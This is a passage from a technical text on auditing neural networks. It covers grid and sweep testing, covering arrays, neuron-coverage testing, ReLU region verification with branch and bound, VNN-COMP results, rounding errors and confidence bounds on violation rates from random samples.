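With a spacing of 0.1, every input is within 0.05 of a grid point, so with a slope of at most 5, its prediction is within 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 of the one listed there. If all eleven listed predictions are at most 0.75, the output never exceeds 1. If one of them is 0.9, the output may still never exceed 1, but the auditor needs a finer grid around that point to prove it. For a classifier, each score can change by up to 0.25, so the label is certain near a grid point only if the top score leads by more than 0.5 there.

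The listed predictions can't supply the slope bound, because the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points is only a lower limit on the true maximum. For the function above, the slope between grid points is zero, while the true maximum is 20. An auditor with access to the weights can get a sound bound by adding up their sizes, which here gives 20 + 40 + 20 = 80. That is four times the true maximum, so the auditor would use a grid four times finer than necessary. Sparse mixture-of-experts models may have no slope bound, because their output can jump where the choice of experts changes.

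Each added feature also multiplies the number of grid points. Ten features at ten values each (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) require 10 billion (10¹⁰) points, which take about 2.8 hours at a million predictions per second. Twenty features require 10²⁰ points, which take about 3.2 million years at the same rate.

Even for ten features, this understates the computation needed, because an input can differ from its nearest grid point in every feature at once. The straight-line distance between them can be as large as 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16. If the prediction changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the guarantee weakens from 0.25 to 0.79. Getting back to 0.25 takes 32 values per feature, or about 10¹⁵ points and 36 years. Methods that analyze whole regions exactly leave no gaps between points, but they have their own drawbacks.

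### Changing one feature at a time

When a full grid is too large, an auditor can vary one feature and leave the others as they are. Suppose that the lender's form asks for income as an amount. The auditor takes one real applicant, replaces their income with each of 20 values in turn, and plots the predictions. This plot is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

Here v is the income and rᵢ stands for all of applicant i's other features. Curves for 10,000 applicants take 200,000 predictions. A partial dependence curve is their average:

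PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

One average curve is much easier to read than 10,000 separate ones, but it can hide interactions between features. Suppose that raising income from £20,000 to £60,000 adds 10 points to a homeowner's score and takes 10 points off a tenant's. If half of the applicants own their homes, the partial dependence curve has the same value at both incomes, as if income didn't matter. The ICE curves would show the score rising for homeowners and falling for tenants. An auditor who wants to know whether a higher income ever lowers the score should look at the individual curves, where a single fall shows that it does.

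Even if no curve falls, the claim is still unproven. On the original form with 20 yes/no features, 524,288 pairs of possible applications differ only in home ownership. Curves for 10,000 applicants cover at most 10,000 of these pairs, or 1.9%.

Sweeps can also produce unrealistic inputs. If the auditor sweeps "years in current job" from 0 to 40, a 25-year-old applicant ends up with 40 years in the job. The training data contained nobody like this, so the prediction may be arbitrary, but it counts as much as any other in the partial dependence average.

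Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves reduce this problem by making only small changes. The auditor divides the feature's range into intervals with end points z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each interval, they take only the applicants whose real value lies inside it, move those applicants to both ends, and average the difference in prediction. Adding up these averages gives the curve:

ALE(zₖ) = Σ over j from 1 to k of (1/nⱼ) Σ over i in interval j of [ f(zⱼ, rᵢ) − f(zⱼ₋₁, rᵢ) ]

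Here nⱼ is the number of applicants in interval j. If going from 0 to 5 years in the job adds 4 points on average, and going from 5 to 10 adds 1, the curve passes through 0, 4 and 5. Analysts usually then shift the whole curve so that it averages zero. The method tests a 25-year-old who has been in the job for three years only with 0 and 5 years. It also needs only two predictions per applicant, or 20,000 in total.

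An ALE curve is still an average, so opposite effects on home owners and tenants cancel out. Each interval also uses different applicants, so the curve doesn't describe what would happen to any one person over the whole range. Staying close to real data is a drawback if the domain includes data-entry errors or deliberately false applications, because the auditor must also check the strange combinations that ALE avoids.

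### Covering every pair of values

Sweeps that start from one applicant never change two features together. A covering array of strength t is a list of inputs that includes every combination of values for every set of t features. For the lender's 20 yes/no features, an array of strength two can include all 760 combinations of values for two features in just eight inputs.

One way to build such a list is to set every feature to 0 in the first input and to make each feature 1 in a different set of four of the other seven inputs. There are 35 such sets, more than enough for 20 features. Any two features are then both 0 in the first input. Two sets of four chosen from seven must overlap, so both features are 1 in at least one input. Because the two sets are different but the same size, each feature is also 1 in some input where the other is 0. Every pair of features therefore takes all four combinations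 of values.

The table shows three of the 20 features in a list built this way.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owns a car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Has a guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No input has a 1 in all three rows. If the model fails exactly when an applicant owns a home, owns a car and has a guarantor, these eight tests will miss the fault, although they cover 100% of pairs. The fault would affect one in eight of all possible applications. Eight inputs drawn at random from the domain would miss it only about 34% of the time, and 100 random inputs would almost certainly find it.

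A covering array of strength three would catch this fault. It has to contain 9,120 combinations, eight for each of the 1,140 sets of three features. A random input contains a given combination with a probability of 1/8, so 69 random inputs miss an average of

9,120 × (7/8)⁶⁹ ≈ 0.9

combinations. Because this average is below one, at least one set of 69 inputs must miss none. Strength three is therefore still cheap, but a fault that needs four particular values can escape it. A list of strength t needs at least 2ᵗ inputs, because any t features have that many combinations of values, so strength 20 requires the full list of 1,048,576.

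The method is most useful if faults depend on only a few features. This is often plausible for hand-written software, where two or three conditions may trigger a branch that contains a mistake. It is less plausible for a neural network, which adds up contributions from many features and may fail only when a dozen of them push in the same direction. If the auditor can prove that a violation depends on at most t features, a covering array of strength t amounts to an exhaustive check. Otherwise, it's a good way to choose varied tests.

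### Covering neurons instead of inputs

Images and free text don't come as a short list of features to combine, so researchers looked for ways to measure how much of the network the tests cover. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on this approach and traces it to DeepXplore, a 2017 testing method. DeepXplore measures neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, on at least one test input.

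In ordinary software testing, tests can't reveal a fault in a program statement that none of them runs. DeepXplore applies the same reasoning to neurons, treating a neuron that stays off during testing as an unexamined part of the network.

The analogy between statement coverage and neuron coverage is imperfect. Running a statement once doesn't prove it correct, but it does execute the step that may contain the mistake. Activating each neuron once may not trigger a network's mistakes, because they usually depend on how strongly many neurons respond together. For example, the three-neuron function with a spike at x = 0.35 outputs 0 at x = 1. The neurons output 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 there, so testing that one input gives 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 without revealing the spike.

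Later measures are stricter. DeepGauge, from 2018, divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. DeepCT checks whether the tests reach combinations of active and inactive neurons within a layer, much as a covering array includes combinations of feature values. Surprise coverage measures how much a test input's internal activations differ from those of the training data, and checks whether the tests include the full range from familiar to surprising.

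DeepXplore found many wrong predictions by searching for inputs that both activated new neurons and made several models disagree, as Ahuja and colleagues describe. Its results therefore don't separate the effect of neuron coverage from the effect of searching for disagreement. According to the survey, Li and colleagues (2019) attributed most of the success of high-coverage tests to adversarial generation, which deliberately searches for inputs the model gets wrong. On natural inputs, they found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the misclassification rate.

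Test-suite size is another possible confounder, because a larger suite tends to have higher coverage and expose more errors. Yan and colleagues removed its effect in 2024 by comparing suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial inputs. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but coverage based on neuron outputs didn't. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that generating tests to increase neuron coverage could make the inputs worse in other ways, such as looking less natural. Guo and colleagues report comparisons in which ordinary gradient-based attacks found more errors than coverage-guided generators, and retraining models for higher coverage didn't improve them.

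One defense of coverage is that it measures the variety of a test suite, which is worth knowing even if it doesn't predict the number of errors. Yan and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for this, because neuron coverage rose as the suites included more classes of image, especially when they started with few. An auditor could therefore treat low coverage as a sign that the tests are too alike, but counting the classes would show much the same thing without access to the neurons.

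The other reply is that the early measures were too crude and that better ones can work. Surprise coverage is the main example, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that one version of it was better than the model's own uncertainty for deciding which inputs to test first. Weiss and colleagues had found in 2022 that an uncertainty score was simpler than coverage measures and did better overall. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues found that some coverage measures correlated with violations of metamorphic relations, but the correlations weren't stable across datasets, relations and test suite sizes.

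Guo and colleagues still call coverage-guided testing a cornerstone of quality assurance for deep learning, but their summary of the experiments supports a weaker claim. They conclude that higher structural coverage doesn't necessarily improve error detection and that its value as a measure of adequate testing has come under serious scrutiny. They recommend new measures tied to the property being tested, such as robustness or fairness. This evidence justifies an auditor in rejecting high neuron coverage as proof of thorough testing, but it doesn't rule out every internal measure as a way of choosing tests.

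Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Of the 89 papers, 50 used LeNet, a simple network for recognising digits. Guo and colleagues describe GPT-style language models as largely unexplored. Recording which neurons respond also takes a lot of computing resources in models with billions of activations. After discussions at a research seminar, Zheng and colleagues argued in 2026 that tests based mainly on neural coverage give limited evidence about the safety of a whole vehicle or robot. They propose instead measuring coverage of structured scenarios and of the system's behaviour.

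## Checking regions of inputs instead of single inputs

For a ReLU network, an auditor with weight access can close the gaps between listed inputs by checking whole regions, because the network is linear inside each one. Take a network with one input and three units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

Checking f only at even numbers misses its peak of 1 at x = 1, just as the grid missed the spike at 0.35. Working out which units are on for each x gives the whole function.

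| Input | Units that are on | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | first | x |
| 1 < x ≤ 2 | first and second | 2 − x |
| x > 2 | all three | 0 |

A linear function on an interval with two endpoints takes its largest and smallest values at those endpoints. The values at 0, 1 and 2, together with the two flat intervals, are therefore enough to prove that the output stays between 0 and 1 for every real input.

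The pieces also show every violation. If the output should stay at or below 0.5, the violations are exactly the inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. If x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 3, the violation rate is exactly 25%.

### How many regions there are

An activation pattern records which units are on, so each activation region has its own pattern. Each of N units can be on or off, so there are at most 2ᴺ patterns. The three-unit network could have eight patterns but has only four, because x − 2 can't be positive while x − 1 is negative.

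With one hidden layer and one input, each unit switches at a single point, so N units give at most N + 1 regions. Depth allows many more. Each extra layer can fold the input range over on itself, as the absolute-value network did when its second layer turned two pieces into four. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the best choice of weights for a network with d inputs and L layers of n units gives at least

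⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × Σ over j from 0 to d of C(n, j)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from n. With five inputs and six layers of 50 units, this comes to 2.4 × 10³¹. That is far below the 2³⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns that 300 units allow on paper, but still far too many to list.

Networks with ordinary weights have many fewer regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that a randomly initialised network has, on average, at most roughly as many regions as the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever its depth. In the paper's experiments, the count stayed near that level during training. For 300 units and five inputs, the bound is about 300⁵, or 2.4 × 10¹², and checking that many regions at a million per second would take 28 days. The bound is little help with images, because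 for 784 pixels it is about 300⁷⁸⁴, which is much larger than 2³⁰⁰, the number of on/off patterns that 300 units can have.

An auditor can't easily find out how many regions a particular network has, either. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that researchers define a region in several ways, which can give different counts. The three-unit network has four activation regions but only three different linear formulas, because f(x) = 0 on both sides of the peak. The paper proves that counting regions is generally intractable under these definitions. Even with one hidden layer, it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is hard. For some definitions, an algorithm can count the regions with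 a manageable amount of memory, but it may still take too long to finish.

Listing regions is still practical for some small networks, especially if the domain is a small box of inputs that contains few regions. A program pushes the box through the network one layer at a time. Whenever a unit is on for part of the current set and off for the rest, the program splits the set in two and continues with both parts. At the end, it checks the property on each part by linear programming, a standard way to find the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes several programs of this kind. One of them, NNV, can build the complete set of violating inputs when a property fails.

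### Bounding and splitting

Most properties don't require the exact function on every region. If a rough bound already proves that the output is safe on a large part of the domain, the auditor never has to divide that part up. Verification programs therefore use a search called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the current set of inputs.
2. If the bounds prove the property, this set is finished.
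3. Otherwise, try some actual inputs. If one violates the property, stop, because the property is false.
4. If none does, pick a unit that could be on or off, split the set into those two cases, and repeat for each.

Suppose that x lies between −1 and 3, and the property is that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. The simplest bounds come from interval propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The three units receive inputs in the ranges −1 to 3, −2 to 2 and −3 to 1, so their outputs lie between 0 and 3, 0 and 2, and 0 and 1. Taking the highest value where a unit has a positive weight and the lowest where it has a negative one gives

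f(x) ≤ 3 − 2×0 + 1 = 4

This is much too high. The first unit outputs 3 only at x = 3, and the second outputs 0 only when x is at most 1, so no input produces both outputs.

Linear bounds reduce this problem by keeping x in the formula. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. Applying it to the first and third units gives 3(x + 1)/4 and (x + 1)/4. The second unit has a negative weight, so it needs the lower bound, α(x − 1). Together they give

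f(x) ≤ x + 1 − 2α(x − 1)

The right-hand side still reaches 4 with α = 0 or α = 1, but with α = ½ it equals 2 for every x. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find good values of α in large networks.

The bound of 2 is still above 1.5, and trying a few inputs finds no violation, so we split on the second unit.

If it is off, x is at most 1. The third unit is then off too, so f(x) = ReLU(x) ≤ 1, which proves the property for this half.

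If it is on, x is at least 1. The first unit is then on as well, and these two contribute x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The third is undecided, with an input between −1 and 1, so its output is at most (x − 1)/2. Adding these gives

f(x) ≤ 2 − x + (x − 1)/2 = 1.5 − x/2 ≤ 1

Both halves are now proven, and the search did not have to separate all four regions. This saves little work in this example, but in a network with thousands of units, one bound can cover an enormous number of regions.

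In a deep network, the undecided unit is usually in a hidden layer, so "on" and "off" don't correspond to simple ranges of the input. The program instead adds a condition to the bound calculation for each branch, with the unit's input positive in one and negative in the other. It can also split the range of an input. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

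### Why no method is fast on every network

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. Bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete. Adding splits makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and linear programming gives the exact answer. In the worst case, the search needs 2ᴺ branches for N units.

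No known method avoids this kind of worst case, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three conditions with "or". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and the unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, it reaches 1 exactly when every clause is satisfied.

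Each input can be any number from 0 to 1, so a second output has to detect values other than 0 and 1. This output is the sum, over all variables x, of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A method that could quickly decide whether such an input exists for any given network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. This makes verification NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no complete method is fast on every network.

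An encoded puzzle can be easy even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester supplied the 2025 competition with 100 networks of this type, with up to 100 variables and known answers. Kaulen and colleagues report that three of the seven tools solved all 100, while PyRAT solved 59.

### The aircraft networks

The 45 ACAS Xu networks are the classic test for region-based verification. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked them in *Reluplex*, which extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for linear programming. The method treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It fixes these violations one at a time and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repeated fixes fail.

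Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, about 13,000 parameters, and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. The property covers every real-valued sensor reading within its ranges, so the proof doesn't need a rounding step in front of the network, as Jia and Rinard's list of 860,672 states does.

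Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2025, three tools could each solve all 186 queries within 116 seconds per query. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47.

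For each of the 47 violations, an auditor can run the violating input through the network and see the failure. The 139 proofs are harder to check, since an auditor has to trust the verifier or get several verifiers to agree. In 2026, three verifiers got the same 139 proofs and 47 violations.

### What the competition results show

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on the same queries and on equally priced cloud machines. A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a violation. A benchmark is a set of related queries whose time limits should total at most six hours, so most queries get seconds or minutes. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

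The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the regular track, or 95%. This figure depends heavily on the mix of queries, because 1,080 of them concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table shows its results on some benchmarks from both tracks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
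| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The largest network, VGG-16, looks easier to verify than a transformer with 1/2,000 as many parameters. One reason is that some of the VGG-16 queries let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units fixed as on or off. The other image benchmarks are deliberately hard because their designers removed the queries that simple linear bounds could prove. The share of queries solved therefore reflects difficult cases, and an auditor who picked images at random would probably solve a larger share.

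In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and a larger regular track of 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 queries (94%). Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Among tools with no penalties on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the highest share of those queries solved rose from 64.5% to 80%.

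The 2026 edition also shows how much splitting adds. One entry, SuperSimple, searches for violations and then tries linear bounds, but never splits. It solved 1,551 queries, fewer than half of the total. On ACAS Xu it solved 92 of 186, and it proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold. But on another benchmark of small image classifiers, it solved 147 of 180 and the winner solved 152, so splitting sometimes adds little.

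Special training can make networks easier to verify but less accurate. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 queries timed out. The most accurate classifier labelled 85.37% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 60.28% of images were labelled correctly and proven to keep that label when each colour value changes by up to 2/255.

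### Wrong answers from verifiers

Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 entries twice, once accepting a violation only if it reappeared exactly when they ran the input on their own machine, and once allowing an error of one millionth. The counts below include violations that a tool reported without a valid example.

| Tool | Wrong answers, exact scoring | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
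| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer calls its "holds" results "high-confidence but unsound". More worrying, NNV reported that the property held for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, but α,β-CROWN found violations for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 queries received both answers. NNV has both exact methods and a statistical one with only probabilistic guarantees, so an auditor has to know which method produced a given "holds".

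Another benchmark had 50 queries, each with a hidden violation. NeuralSAT reported that the property held for 12 of them, and CORA reported the same for 18. Both tools earned points for these answers under exact scoring but were penalised under scoring with tolerance. The benchmark may favour α,β-CROWN, whose team designed it and which found all 50 violations. But the other tools' answers are still hard to defend, because the violations were planted.

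In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum, which had none the year before. A new tool, Agate, had 955, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. An auditor shouldn't rely on a single verifier to check an important property. Running a second, independently written verifier helps, and checkable certificates like those of Yang and colleagues would be better. The organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

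### How much one proof covers

Most image queries in the competition concern a small box around one picture. A typical query lets each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32 picture change by up to 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each value can stay the same or move one step either way, so the box contains up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, pictures, which is too many to list. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of this size, so a proof for one box has an input coverage of around 10⁻⁵⁹³³. The proof also gives no guarantee for a second photograph of the same object taken from a slightly different angle.

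Proofs about the entire domain are possible when a network has few inputs. The networks in one benchmark are meant to certify that a controlled machine stays safe. They have two to six inputs and up to about 4,000 parameters, and the property being checked must hold over the whole bounded range of states. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 queries in both years, finding that the property held in six and failed in the other six.

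Text needs an extra step, because sentences aren't points in a continuous space. The sentence benchmark uses several variants of each sentence, some with changed characters or words and some reworded by a language model. Another model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the region to check is the smallest box that contains all of a sentence's lists. The query is whether a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found violations in 647.

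A rewording that nobody thought of may land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a violation found inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier and takes the output of the larger language model as given.

### Softmax, smooth units and experts

A softmax at the end of a classifier causes little trouble if the property is about which label wins, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. The verifier can compare the scores directly. For a property about probabilities, it can use bounds on the gaps between scores. If every rival k has a score at least gₖ below that of token 1, then

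p₁ ≥ 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp(−gₖ))

With two rivals and gaps of 3, this guarantees a probability of about 91%. With 49,999 rivals, even gaps of 10 guarantee only about 31%, because the rivals' tiny probabilities could add up to the other 69%. For a language model, the verifier therefore needs either very large gaps or a tighter bound on the rivals' total probability.

Softmax inside attention layers and smooth units such as GELU are harder to handle, because fixing a finite number of on/off decisions no longer makes the network linear. The verifier can still enclose each curve between two straight lines and split the range when the lines are too far apart. For example, the line joining the ends of the curve eᶻ between z = 0 and z = 1 lies up to 0.21 above it. Splitting the range at 0.5 and drawing a line for each half reduces the largest gap to 0.07.

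More cuts make the gap as small as the auditor likes, but never zero. A verifier can eventually prove that an output never exceeds 1.5 if its true maximum is 1.4, but if the maximum is exactly 1.5, the search may never end. Branch and bound is therefore not guaranteed to finish on smooth networks, although in practice it can still prove properties that hold with a margin.

The transformers in the competition are much simpler than those in current use. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers also replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is easier to verify because its scaling is fixed after training. Even so, the best tool in 2025 left 75 of 200 queries unsolved, with 100 seconds allowed for each.

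Expert routing can make a layer's output jump when the selected experts change. The verifier can bound the layer as usual where the selection stays the same, but it has to consider every selection that could occur within the input box. A layer that chooses two of eight experts has 28 possible selections for each token, so 20 tokens give 28²⁰, or about 10²⁹, combinations in that layer. If the bounds prove that the same two experts outscore the other six for a token throughout the box, that token needs no split. Near a tie, the verifier has to check both sides of the jump.

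A benchmark on database software involved a related obstacle. The original system used one small network's prediction to choose which network to run next. The competition's tools either didn't support this switch or made it inconvenient, so the developers trained one larger network to do the whole job. Ladner and colleagues still describe this substitution in 2026. A proof about the larger network doesn't guarantee anything about the original system.

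### When the program rounds

A proof in real arithmetic describes a formula, but computers run a program that rounds. Consider a network with one unit:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

For x between 0 and 5, this equals x, so a verifier that uses real arithmetic will prove that the output never exceeds 5. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. When x is 5, the sum 100,000,005 rounds to 100,000,008 and the program outputs 8, and when x is 3, it outputs 0.

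Weights this extreme are unusual, but smaller errors can change the result when an output is close to its limit. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, a problem they hadn't noticed in earlier competitions. Allowing a small error doesn't fully solve this, because it slightly changes the property being checked. If the limit and the output's true maximum are both exactly 1.5, one tool can correctly prove that the output never exceeds the limit, while another finds an input that counts as a violation only because of rounding.

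The 2026 rules separate these cases. The input must satisfy the stated conditions exactly, and the organisers run it with a fixed software version on a processor of the machine type the team chose. If the output breaks the property exactly, the violation counts in full and overrules any claimed proof. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the violation still gets its points, but the result can't be used against a competing proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that this makes the decision reproducible but doesn't settle whether a borderline violation is real, since another implementation could give a different answer.

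Rounding in the verifier's arithmetic can also cause errors. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and an upper bound that should be 1.5000001 could come out as 1.5. A program can avoid this by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but in 2026 they no longer claimed this for graphics processors, which it uses for large networks.

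The simplest protection against rounding error is to leave a margin between the bound and the limit. In the three-unit example, the bound was 1 and the limit was 1.5, so the proof still holds if the combined rounding error is below 0.5. To use this argument, the auditor needs an upper bound on the deployed program's rounding error over the whole box, which a few test runs can't establish.

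## What a random sample shows

In random sampling, the auditor draws n inputs from the input distribution, runs the model once on each, and checks each response against the property. The results give a confidence bound on the violation rate. Unlike region proofs, this method doesn't require access to the weights or a network that the verifier can handle.

### A sample with no violations

If the true violation rate is p, each draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

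(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n random draws contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up, so 3,000 draws without a failure give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% describes the procedure. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

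A violation rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows 100,000 violations a day in a service that answers 100 million queries daily. To show that the service produces at most one a day, the auditor would need 300 million clean draws, or three days of its entire traffic. Counting clean draws can't establish this with a smaller sample, although estimators that use more than outputs can sometimes estimate rates far below 1/n, where n is the number of draws.

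### A sample with violations

When k of the n draws are violations, the Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning in both directions. Its upper limit U is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit L is the rate at which k or more would:

Σ over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σ over i from k to n of C(n, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

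Three violations in 3,000 draws give a two-sided 95% interval of 0.02% to 0.29% for the violation rate. An auditor who needs only an upper limit can assign the whole 5% error probability to that side, which lowers the limit to 0.26%. For a sample of n draws with no violations, the same choice lowers the upper limit from 3.7/n to 3/n.

A test that requires a sample with no violations will often fail a good model. Suppose the limit is 1 violation in 1,000 draws and the model's true rate is half that. The model will produce no violations in 3,000 draws only 22% of the time. Allowing a few violations means fewer good models fail, but the test then needs more draws.

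| Violations allowed | Draws needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a model with a rate of 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The auditor has to pick a row before starting. Someone who plans for 3,000 draws, finds one violation and continues to 4,700 has given the model two chances to pass, so a model exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

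### Why the usual error bars fail

Evaluations of language models that report error bars mostly use a simpler formula. If r is the observed rate, the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √( r(1 − r)/n )

This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent draws roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on it on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. When every answer gets the same mark, r is 0 or 1 and the interval has zero width.

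The simulation spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, but auditors usually deal with rates close to 0, where the formula is much less accurate. If the true rate is 1%, then 37% of samples of 100 contain no violations. The formula gives an interval from 0 to 0 for each of these samples, so its 95% intervals contain the true rate at most 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, and call Clopper–Pearson too wide. Their advice is sensible for average scores, but Clopper–Pearson is safer for setting an upper limit on the rate of rare violations. When a sample of n outputs contains no violations, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n. A model that commits violations at that rate would still produce a sample with none 6.7% of the time, which is more than the 5% the auditor promised.

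### Testing many properties

An auditor who checks 100 properties at 95% confidence should expect some wrong bounds. If every property's violation rate were exactly at the limit and the violations were unrelated across properties, about five properties would pass by luck.

The standard correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error among the properties. With m properties, each gets 5%/m, and the bound for a clean sample becomes

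p ≈ ln(m/0.05)/n

For 100 properties and 3,000 draws, the bound is 7.6/3,000, or about 2.5 in 1,000. The chance that at least one of the 100 bounds is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the violations are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The bound grows slowly with the number of properties, and a million properties would raise it only to 5.6 in 1,000.

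No correction is necessary if the auditor will make a claim only when the sample shows no violations of any of the 100 properties, because any property with a violation rate above 3/n would show at least one violation with a probability of at least 95%. The auditor does need the correction to report bounds for the remaining properties after some fail, or to report a single property chosen after looking at the results for all 100.

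### Draws that are not independent

The calculations so far treat each draw as independent evidence, but test sets often contain groups of related items, such as ten questions about one passage. A single error in processing the passage may make all ten of the model's answers wrong.

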